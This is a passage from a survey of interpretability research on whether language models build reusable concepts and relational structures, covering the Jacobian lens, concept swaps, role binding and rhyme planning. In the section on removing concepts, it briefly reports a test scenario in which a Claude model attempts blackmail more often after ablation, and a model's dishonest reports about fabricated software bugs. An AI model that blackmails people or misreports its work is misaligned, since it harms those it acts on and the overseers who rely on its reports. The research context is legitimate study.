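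To isolate the shared part, they averaged each concept's activations over all its forms and examples, then kept the ten main axes along which the 18 averages differ. This ten-dimensional subspace separates the concepts well partly because it was chosen to do so. In a fairer test, they derived the subspace from nine concepts and applied it to the other nine. Probes then identified the concept 29 to 36 per cent of the time in the three models with full results, which is some evidence that the subspace extends to concepts it was not derived from.

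For a causal test, they patched activations from one form into another form of the same example. They replaced either the whole activation or only the part inside the subspace:

h(patched) = h(target) + BᵀB · (h(source) − h(target))

The rows of B are the ten axes, so BᵀB keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. They then counted how many of the model's ten likeliest next tokens stayed the same:

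| What the patch replaced | Tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 44–56% |
| Ten main axes of overall variation | 60–74% |
| The shared subspace | 90–96% |
| Ten random directions | about 99% |

Yuan and Su's design cannot support their conclusion that the subspace is causally sufficient for reasoning across forms, because the source and target always express the same concept. A patch that does nothing therefore gets a perfect score, and patching random directions scores almost as high. The results show only that the subspace's contents are compatible across forms. Removing the subspace did change the output somewhat, but Yuan and Su report no comparison with removing random directions. The figures also seem to contain an error, since all five estimates for the shared subspace lie above their own confidence intervals. GPT-2 XL's estimate, for example, is 0.904, with an interval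 from 0.82 to 0.89.

They also found that patching whole activations from English prose into mathematical notation preserved 65 to 73 per cent of the top tokens, while patching them into code preserved only 16 to 22 per cent. They attribute this to a divide between descriptions and procedures. However, patching from English into Chinese prose preserved only 27 to 50 per cent, although both are descriptions. The next token depends on the script as well as the content, so this measure cannot isolate the reasoning.

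### The Jacobian lens

A stronger test is to put a different concept into the activations and check whether the answer changes to match. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started with the narrower question of which of its representations a model could put into words.

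Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer affects the end of the computation. If the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pairing of a number in the earlier stream with a number in the final one. The lens uses an average of many such matrices:

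J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers a thousand prompts, every position t in each prompt, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's normal last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here, norm rescales the vector, W converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each token also has a direction at every layer ℓ, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row of W · J(ℓ).

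The averaging is necessary because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a general tendency to produce a word with the particular way the model uses the concept in that prompt. Suppose that a small push along a direction for France raises the score of "France" by 0.2 in all thousand prompts. In ten of them, which ask for a capital, it also raises "Paris" by 3. The averages are 0.2 for "France" and 0.03 for "Paris", so the direction is labeled as one for France. Averaging mostly removes effects that differ from prompt to prompt and keeps the consistent ones. The method does not need a thousand prompts, since the lens recovered hidden concepts better than two older methods even when it was averaged over only ten.

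Averaging the Jacobian loses much of the information. Wang and Reid (2026) found in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that an averaged Jacobian spanning 39 layers of the open model Qwen3.6-27B predicted the model's most likely next token only 2 per cent of the time. But it still carried the concept *Italy* when the prompt mentioned only a "country shaped like a boot".

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that combine only a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. In Sonnet 4.5, meaningful J-space content appears about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, and a prediction of the next word replaces it at about 92 per cent. J-space content accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in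 activations.

### Swapping one concept for another

The researchers exchange two concepts by measuring how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contains and switching the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. In one experiment, they swapped *France* for *China* in prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". The same swap led the model to answer the first prompt with China's capital and the second with its main language.

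The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps per question. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's most likely output in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials. Swaps worked best for countries, whose J-lens vectors were strongly present before the intervention, and poorly for number words, whose vectors were weak. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions the lens does not capture.

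This experiment passes the causal test that the patches between prose and code did not. Swapping in a new concept changes the answers to several different questions in ways that fit that concept. This also supports recurrence, because different computations respond to the same vector. However, at normal strength the swap failed to produce the expected answer in most trials.

The method also works when the concept never appears in the text. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" activated *spider* in the middle layers, and swapping it for *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. When Sonnet 4.5 read a request in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and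 "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This fits the earlier findings about shared concepts and the special status of English.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built separate probes for the unspoken concepts by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. Only 10 to 15 per cent of a typical probe's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent. Even this smaller effect depended on the J-space, since the success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space values at their original level.

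### Representations that can be read but are not used

A probe could therefore recognise a concept largely from a part of the activation that has little influence on the model's answer, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses that information.

Similar geometry has the same weakness as evidence. Yuan and Su found that different models arrange the 18 concepts similarly within their subspaces, with correlations of at least 0.77 between the distances. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that even language and vision models agree approximately in J-space, up to a rotation. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so these models place the same concepts near each other. That could happen because they learned from descriptions and pictures of the same world. A model could have this geometry without using it, and comparing distances cannot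 show whether it does.

Gurnee and colleagues found a concept that is readable in every task but used in only some. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the lens showed the name of the language about equally often whatever the task. When they replaced the concept *Spanish* with *French*, the model named the passage's language as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

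The model must have another source of information about the language for those last two tasks. The researchers applied the swap only to the tokens of the question, so the model could have taken that information from the unedited passage. A similar experiment avoids this problem because the researchers edited every position. The model had to track the length of a line of text. When asked for the number of characters, it answered 46, and a swap that turned forties into sixties changed this to 65. When it had to continue the text and break the lines in the right place, the count did not appear in the lens, and the same swap did not affect the line breaks.

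This partly supports the fracture hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues. The model represents the length of a line in at least two ways, one for laying out text and one for answering questions about the length. However, the representation used for questions is reusable, since it also worked for a question about the first letter of the number.

### Removing concepts and tracing where they go

To test how much the model depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. The quality of translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on sentiment classification,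 multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text barely declined. Accuracy on math problems also dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

Not every task therefore needs the J-space, but this experiment cannot show whether any one concept has a specific role. Two other experiments removed selected concepts. In one, a test scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, removing J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objects that the edit may mainly stop the model from writing such words in its reasoning. The written reasoning then influences what the model does.

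The other experiment used a version of Haiku 4.5 trained to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task. Although nobody interrupted it during testing, its average dishonesty score in reports about fabricated software bugs was 0.07, compared with 0.25 before the training. Removing the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Removing them from the original model left its score at 0.25, which suggests that the training worked largely by making these concepts active. On a second benchmark, removing the vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

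If many computations use J-space concepts, the network should distribute them widely. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but did not amplify the output directions of individual neurons more than random ones. Some of this effect may follow from the definition of a J-lens vector as a direction to which later layers respond. The researchers also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between positions most strongly and faithfully. Disabling these heads left 67 per cent of the top 25 lens words in place at the worst-affected layers, while disabling random heads left 86 per cent. When researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations, disabling the copying heads also reduced how often the model reported it, from 54 to 9 per cent.

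Nanda gives a reason to expect such a common format. If many circuits write the concept *basketball* and many others read it, a consistent direction means none of them has to handle several versions. But if one circuit produces a concept for just one other, the two can use a direction that other circuits don't. The separate count for line breaks may be an example.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They acknowledge that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, whereas a standard transformer passes information through each layer once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026)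 add that workspace theory predicts dedicated neurons in the brain, while the J-space shares its units with everything else. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the writer Erik Hoel objects that Gurnee and colleagues' paper drops most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany the ability to report. These points weaken the analogy with the brain, but a model's concepts can be reusable even if the analogy fails.

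### Replications and limits

Wang and Reid repeated the main experiments on Qwen3.6-27B:

| Experiment | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| One swap, several kinds of question | 40% | 42% |
| Swap of an unspoken concept | 54–70% | 52% |
| Swap of the word the model is about to name | 59–88% | 69% |
| Report of a concept inserted from outside | most trials | none |

The swaps replicated well, and Wang and Reid also tested specificity. When they removed the J-lens vector of the concept a question was about, such as a country, Qwen still answered 26 of 36 questions correctly. Removing an unrelated word's vector changed none of the answers. The effect is therefore specific to the concept, but the measure of necessity introduced earlier is only 1 − 26/36 = 0.28.

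As with backup heads, a low value can mean that the model compensates for what was removed. Wang and Reid also tested Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times. The model still gave all 42 answers when they removed a concept during the second pass only, but it gave 30 when they removed the concept during the second, third and fourth passes.

When Wang and Reid asked Qwen to hold a list of words in mind, the lens found on average fewer than one of them at a time. They attribute this to the lens, which they think cannot detect ideas that do not currently affect the next word. That cannot be true in general, because when Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers.

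In the external commentary, Nanda and two colleagues report a less successful replication on the same Qwen model, using a lens averaged over 25 prompts. The multilingual experiments worked, the effect on reports was weak, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because they made a mistake or because the model is weaker. For questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suggests that *France* and *Paris* may both contain a general direction for Frenchness, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. In the Claude models, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for those models. Even if the explanation holds for Qwen, it mainly weakens the claim that the model reasons in steps, because a direction for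 Frenchness that helps answer questions about capitals, languages and food would still be a reusable concept.

The lens's most serious limit is its vocabulary. Barez and colleagues note that it works mainly on tokens, so it can name *France* but has to show "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Some of its output makes no sense to them, and they don't know whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. The lens also ranks words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model relates them, which matters for studying structures that a model builds from a prompt.

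Chinese tokens may reveal concepts in the lens that English tokens miss, because Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". Nanda and colleagues found that these tokens often appear in the lens when a sentence is ambiguous, as in puns, crossword clues and the first lines of poems. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, which suggests they may represent a reusable reasoning step rather than a thing. However, the evidence that Qwen needs them is weak, because removing their directions had little effect and steering can also change behaviour by disrupting the model.

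## Relations and plans built from the prompt

A list of active concepts doesn't show how they are related. After reading "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", a model needs to know who is whose daughter, not just the three names and the idea of a daughter, to work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother. This family isn't stored in the weights, so the model has to represent these relations as it reads the prompt and use them later to answer a question.

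Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied how 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters infer relationships from a prompt. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things and then asked about another that followed from them. The 14 settings included family trees, height comparisons, gene networks and equalities between variables. In most settings, models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably without worked examples, and they did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

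### Splicing two families

Qin and colleagues call their main method a *mosaic experiment*. They combine activations from two prompts and then ask the model questions about the result. One prompt describes Alice, Beth and Carol as above, and the other reads "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." In every layer, they replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". They left the other activations from Alice's prompt unchanged, including those at the second "Beth".

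The model might store a relationship as a tag on one of the people, much as models seem to store facts from training. Eve's activations would then carry the tag "has mother Daisy", and the model should name Daisy as her mother. Or it might represent the relationship without names and bind the names to it. The splice would then put Eve's name in Beth's place, and the model should name Alice as her mother.

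The model answered "Alice" and gave "Daisy" almost no extra probability. It also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, although neither prompt connects the two. This second answer helps to identify what the nameless part contains:

| What the model might store | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| A tag on each person | Daisy | no prediction |
| The order of the words | Alice | none |
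| Two separate mother–daughter pairs | Alice | none |
| One structure with three roles | Alice | Carol |
| *Actual answers* | Alice | Carol |

The model's answers fit a single structure in which the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second are the same person. If the model stored only the order of the words, the splice would amount to "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which gives Eve no daughter. Storing two separate mother-daughter pairs would also leave Eve without a daughter, because only the name Beth connected them. When asked who Alice's daughter was, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names now occupied the middle role.

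Two more experiments tested whether the model relied on the positions of the names. In one, the researchers swapped the activations at "Alice" and "Beth". In the other, they padded the prompts with spaces to record each name's activations at the other's usual position. If position had determined the relationship, Beth should have become Alice's mother, but the answers hardly changed.

### A name plus a role

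The simplest way to bind a name to a role is to add two vectors. The activations at a name would then be

a(name, role) ≈ n(name) + r(role)

where *n* depends only on the name and *r* only on the role. Subtracting the activations for one name in two different roles should cancel the name and leave a *role-swap vector*:

δ = a(Daisy, granddaughter) − a(Daisy, grandmother) ≈ r(granddaughter) − r(grandmother)

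Qin and colleagues computed this vector from two prompts, one in which Daisy was the grandmother and one in which she was the granddaughter. When they added it to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as though Alice and Carol had exchanged places. The same thing happened in most settings and models. A name contributes roughly the same vector whatever its role, and Fodor and Pylyshyn believed systematic thought requires shared parts of this kind.

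The role-swap vector changes the model's answers and works for names it was not computed from, so it passes the tests of causal use and reach. But the researchers only combined prompts that shared a setting and sentence pattern. Their splices show that a role can be reused across names, but they don't show whether the grandmother's role resembles that of the tallest person in a comparison of heights, or whether a role vector from one phrasing would work in another.

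### Stored links and false memories

The model could store only the stated links, from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and combine them when a question requires it. Or it could work out everyone's place in the family while reading, so that Carol's activations already mark her as Alice's granddaughter.

To separate these possibilities, Qin and colleagues wrote a prompt with a different first link: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the activations for "has daughter Carol" from this prompt into the original one. If those activations contained Carol's place in the whole family, the model should have treated her as Alice's sister, but its answers generally fitted "granddaughter". The "map" is therefore closer to a list of links between relatives than a record of each person's place in the family.

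The exceptions were mostly in family trees. When the researchers copied activations in the opposite direction, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions according to the family that supplied Carol's activations and others according to the family that received them. The model probably also keeps some information about a person's overall place. Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which kind of information it uses.

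To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model has to find Beth's role, follow the link from it to the mother's role, and find the name that goes with that role. Attention can do the first and last steps because it uses keys to find stored values. Finding a role from a name requires the name in the key and the role in the value, and finding a name from a role requires the reverse.

Qin and colleagues tested this by erasing names from selected keys and values, replacing each key or value with its average over 100 prompts about other people. Gemma 3 27B still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the first half of the layers and the values of the second half, but failed when they remained only in the early values and late keys. The researchers could then erase names from all but about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total, before performance fell much. Those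 200 are sufficient but may not be necessary, since at some stages the discarded keys and values also worked by themselves.

Because the two lookups are separate, the researchers could implant a memory that is false in only one direction. They replaced the values that held Alice's name with the corresponding values for Daisy. The edit was so specific that the model now named Daisy as Beth's mother but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, even though the two answers are inconsistent.

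The form of the question also matters, because a model can answer "Is Beth's mother Alice?" by comparing two roles, without retrieving any name. For such questions, the reduced set contained 143 keys and only 16 values, and editing Alice's keys changed answers from yes to no and from no to yes.

### Roles inferred from examples

In the family prompts, words such as "daughter" state the relationship. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 70B could infer a relationship that the prompt does not state. They gave it two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, as in "lamp river lamp, stone cup stone, green fork". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "green", whereas under ABB it would be "fork". The model was right 95 per cent of the time, even though the words were random and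 ordinary associations between them could not help.

Yang and colleagues traced the answer through three stages. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within each example. At the second "lamp", they find the first "lamp" and pass on mainly its position in the example, which marks the word as an A. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the sequence of As and Bs in the examples to predict that an A comes next. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the A in the unfinished example and copy "green" to the output.

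The evidence comes from patching between prompts in which the same word has different roles. For example, "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but that last word is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. Exchanging activations at that word shifted the answer towards the other pattern, which could not have happened if the activations encoded only the word. When the researchers disabled the most important heads at any of the three stages, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same result with the least important heads from the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of them.

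The roles are not completely abstract, since the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads also contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest these traces might explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on a similar task to find out when such roles develop. At the last word of the example, they subtracted the average activation for one role and added the average for the other. This switched the answer to the one the other pattern required in almost none of the prompts after training on 200 different examples, and in 100 per cent of them after training on 100,000 or more.

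The models trained on 200 examples had not learned the task, so comparing models that had is more informative. Among these, the flip rate was 98 per cent when any word could have either role in training, but close to zero when every word always had the same role, even though those models were nearly perfect on ordinary test examples. They had probably learned which words go with which role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the words, models trained this way on a small vocabulary failed.

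Plain networks without attention also developed the roles when their training data were varied enough, so transformers were not essential. In these experiments, conventional training produced a shared structure when the data made word-by-word shortcuts unreliable, which qualifies Kumar and colleagues' argument that such training tends to fracture concepts. A language model's training text is varied as a whole, but it may not be varied on every topic.

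The small transformers also completed the task differently from Llama 3. They had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, later layers gradually rotated the residual stream until the required word lay along the directions that determine the output. Heads with similar roles can therefore be followed by quite different later steps in different models.

### A conceptual subspace that examples refine

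Most prompts use words with familiar meanings, so a model has to combine what it reads with what it already knows. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a reverse dictionary task in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. The prompt pairs descriptions of objects with their names, then describes another object for the model to name. Llama 3.1 70B gave the exact word 75 per cent of the time after one example and 88 per cent after 24.

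Xu and colleagues found a subspace in which the objects kept nearly the same arrangement from layer to layer, starting around the middle of the model's 80 layers. The arrangements produced by different sets of examples became steadily more alike as the number of examples rose from 1 to 24, but only slightly more alike after that.

To test whether the model uses this subspace, they corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the subspace's contents from the original run. They measured how much of the lost log-probability of the correct word came back:

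recovery = [log p(restored) − log p(corrupted)] ÷ [log p(original) − log p(corrupted)]

With 24 examples, recovery peaked at 91 per cent when the researchers had corrupted the examples' descriptions, 88 per cent when they had corrupted the examples' names and 98 per cent when they had corrupted the final description. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less. Removing the subspace at the most sensitive layers cut the correct word's probability to less than about 40 per cent of its normal value, but the model could still partly do the task. Removal did less damage when the prompt had more examples, possibly because the extra examples gave the model other ways to reach the answer.

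Xu and colleagues also moved information between prompts with different examples. They took the difference between the activations for two objects in one prompt and added it in another prompt to turn one object into the other. With many examples, this worked almost as well as using a difference from the same prompt. But they first had to learn a rotation from one prompt's subspace to the other's, using a separate set of objects. The arrangement of the concepts carries over, while the directions that represent them can change with the examples, which makes the structure semi-stable. It is also only partly built from the prompt, since the model's knowledge of the objects comes from its weights.

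### Planning a rhyme

A structure built from the prompt can also represent text the model has not yet written. In the experiment by Lindsey and colleagues described earlier, a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the line that had to rhyme with "grab it". The line was usually "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The experiment tested the initial guess of Anthropic's researchers that Claude wrote poetry word by word, with the rhyme having little influence until the end of the line.

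Features for other possible rhymes were also active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the context. The same edits had no effect at other positions. The edits also changed the middle of the line. For example, "a powerful" replaced "like a starving", which leads to an animal.

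This last observation matters because a model can rhyme a couplet without planning. It could write the line freely and look back at "grab it" only when it needs the final word. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes *forward planning*, which creates an early representation of the goal, from *backward planning*, which uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the goal.

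They looked for both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 first lines ending in that sound and averaged the activations near the end of the line. They subtracted one average from another to get a steering vector, which they added at a single token. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

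Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model complete the second line. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The beginning of the second line therefore makes a rhyming word more likely, even without the first line. Maar and colleagues found similar effects in answers to questions, where steering at the question mark affected both the noun and the choice between "a" and "an" before it.

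Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. Two other studies are more cautious. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui decoded the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and more clearly in larger ones. But when they patched the activations, only Gemma 3 27B depended on this information. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a representation as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that make room for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" was to follow. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

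The results may conflict less than they seem to. For each model, Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position where steering worked best, often the last word of the first line. Every model needs the sound of that word to rhyme, so changing it changes the task as well as any plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a stronger form of planning when it chose the word "rabbit" at the line break and wrote towards it, but the evidence for this form covers few models.

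### Structures that models encode but hardly use

Researchers can decode some rhyme information that the model does not use, and the same problem occurs with other kinds of information. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call such representations *inert* in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*.

Lepori and colleagues arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid or line and gave models a long sequence of words produced by moving at random between neighbours. Earlier research had found that the activations for the words gradually take on the shape of the grid, with neighbouring words close together. They confirmed this in four open models (OLMo 2 13B and three versions of Gemma 3), then tested whether the models could use the grid.

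In one test, the models only had to name a possible next word. They did this reliably when the sequence was in their own reply and they could continue it, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the models used them.

The other test, *adaptive world modelling*, followed the sequence with examples of a rule, such as pairing every word with the one two steps below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did best on four-by-four grids, where they were right about 40 per cent of the time for moves of one or two steps. Simple guessing would do almost as well. For one step, picking a random neighbour of the word succeeds a third of the time. For two steps, the grid allows only eight pairs and the prompt shows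 six of them, so a model that picked at random from the words missing from the examples would also be right a third of the time.

When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy rose substantially, to above 75 per cent for some models, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The activations also reflected the grid less well during the examples of the rule, when applying the rule required the grid, than during the random sequence.

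Gemma 3 27B was tested in both this study and the experiments with Alice's family, so the contrast is not simply between strong and weak models. The family prompts name each relationship with a familiar word, whereas nothing in the random sequence marks one neighbour as above and another as below. If models mostly store links in pairs, as Qin and colleagues found, a set of unlabelled links gives them little to combine into "two steps down". The grid may even be a by-product. If a word's activations pick up some information about the words next to it, neighbours will become similar and a grid will appear in the measurements, whether or not any later computation uses it.

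Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in games, where models' estimates of an opponent only weakly affected the moves the models made.

### Reasoning about everyday situations

The experiments with families and letter patterns deliberately remove most of the content. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested problems in which content could affect the response but shouldn't. In one, people and language models read "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around" and had to say where Chicago is now. The answer is still north, and it would be the same if a painting replaced Chicago. But both people and models were more accurate about distant places such as cities than about nearby objects such as paintings.

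Some substitutions made an extreme difference to people's answers. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people realised that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent did when the coffee was replaced with stew. The 46 models in the study tended to make the same errors as people, and Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive to such substitutions.

Studdiford and Lupyan then used patching to classify attention heads. A head is *abstraction-sensitive* if the model's answer depends on how the head responds to a change in the relationship, such as "North" to "South". It is *content-sensitive* if the answer depends more on how the head responds to an irrelevant change, such as "painting" to "mountain". The models had both kinds. Disabling the content-sensitive heads made a model's answers much less like people's. Disabling the abstraction-sensitive heads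 had less effect than disabling random ones.

This is evidence against the idea that models routinely reason about everyday situations using abstract roles, which stay the same whatever fills them. It is weaker evidence that abstract roles do nothing, because the main measure was similarity to people, who were right only 71 per cent of the time. If a head helps a model avoid a common human mistake, removing it may not make the model less similar to people. Disabling the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than disabling the abstract ones, but the statistical evidence for that difference was much weaker.

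Content effects pose another problem for the scaffold claim, because it is hard to see how anyone would have predicted the gap between coffee and stew. Without an independent account of which words cause errors, calling the structure "semi-stable" does little to explain them.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Models that reason at length before answering might overcome either problem, since they have more time to build a structure and more opportunities to use it. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* tests this with QwQ-32B on block-stacking puzzles. The disguised version replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack". The model solved 96 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and 35 per cent of those disguised with one set of names.

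The researchers used 15 sets of names and tracked the activations for each action as the model reasoned, typically for about 16,000 tokens. Until around token 7,000, the activations for the same action under different names became more alike, while those for different actions grew further apart. By then, the representation of "attack" reflected its function in the puzzle more than its association with violence.

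To test whether this refinement affects performance, the researchers averaged the refined activations for each action over the different names and added these averages early in the model's reasoning on new puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points, and by more than it did with random vectors, so the refined representations have some effect. But the average gain was small, and random vectors also helped in the early layers, perhaps by disrupting the words' ordinary meanings. The model also kept reasonable accuracy when one vector replaced the activations for every action, so much of its performance must depend on something else.

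The refinement also doesn't depend on training for long reasoning. When QwQ's base model read reasoning that QwQ had written, the base model's representations changed in nearly the same way. This fits the findings of Lepori and colleagues, whose models formed grids without that training. QwQ adds the ability to write a long text in which the representations can develop, and to keep using them.

In tests by Lepori and colleagues, reasoning models only partly overcame the problem of unused structures. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models sometimes applied the rules to words arranged on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the grid problems almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. Removing the written reasoning consistently made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash substantially better.

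Longer reasoning does not remove the influence of content either. QwQ's accuracy on the disguised puzzles ranged from 5 to 47 per cent depending on the names. It did worst when the new words suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they had little to do with one another. In the everyday situations, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90 and 87 per cent of the time, well above the human average. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine how these models reached their answers, so the improvement could come from more abstract roles or from a larger stock of familiar patterns.

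## Whether the same components do the same task

The prompts "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" have the same answer. The first describes the task, and the second shows it through examples. If a model has a reusable structure for naming capitals, the same parts of the network should produce the answer to both. Researchers test this by finding the attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons that an answer depends on, then comparing them across prompts and tasks.

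### Function vectors and shared circuits

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of word pairs, such as words with their opposites, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers, so that the lists no longer showed the task, and inserted one head's average output at a time. On these shuffled prompts, they measured

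effect of a head = p(correct answer with the head's average inserted) − p(correct answer without it)

In GPT-J, a task's *function vector* is the sum of ten attention heads' average outputs on that task. These ten were chosen from the model's 448 heads because they had the largest effects across many tasks.

Adding this vector to a prompt that contained a single word and no examples often made GPT-J perform the task. GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures count only words that the models got right when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of *x* 0.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 67.7 per cent with it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so it probably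 starts a computation in later layers instead of supplying the answer.

These results are good evidence that the heads have a causal influence and that it extends across tasks. The same ten heads are used in every task, but what they add to the residual stream depends on the task.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method that extracts a *task vector* from the residual stream without selecting any heads. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), the two methods extract similar representations, and both kinds of vector tend to work only when taken from certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. The model therefore seems to form this representation at the point of use rather than carry it through the whole text.

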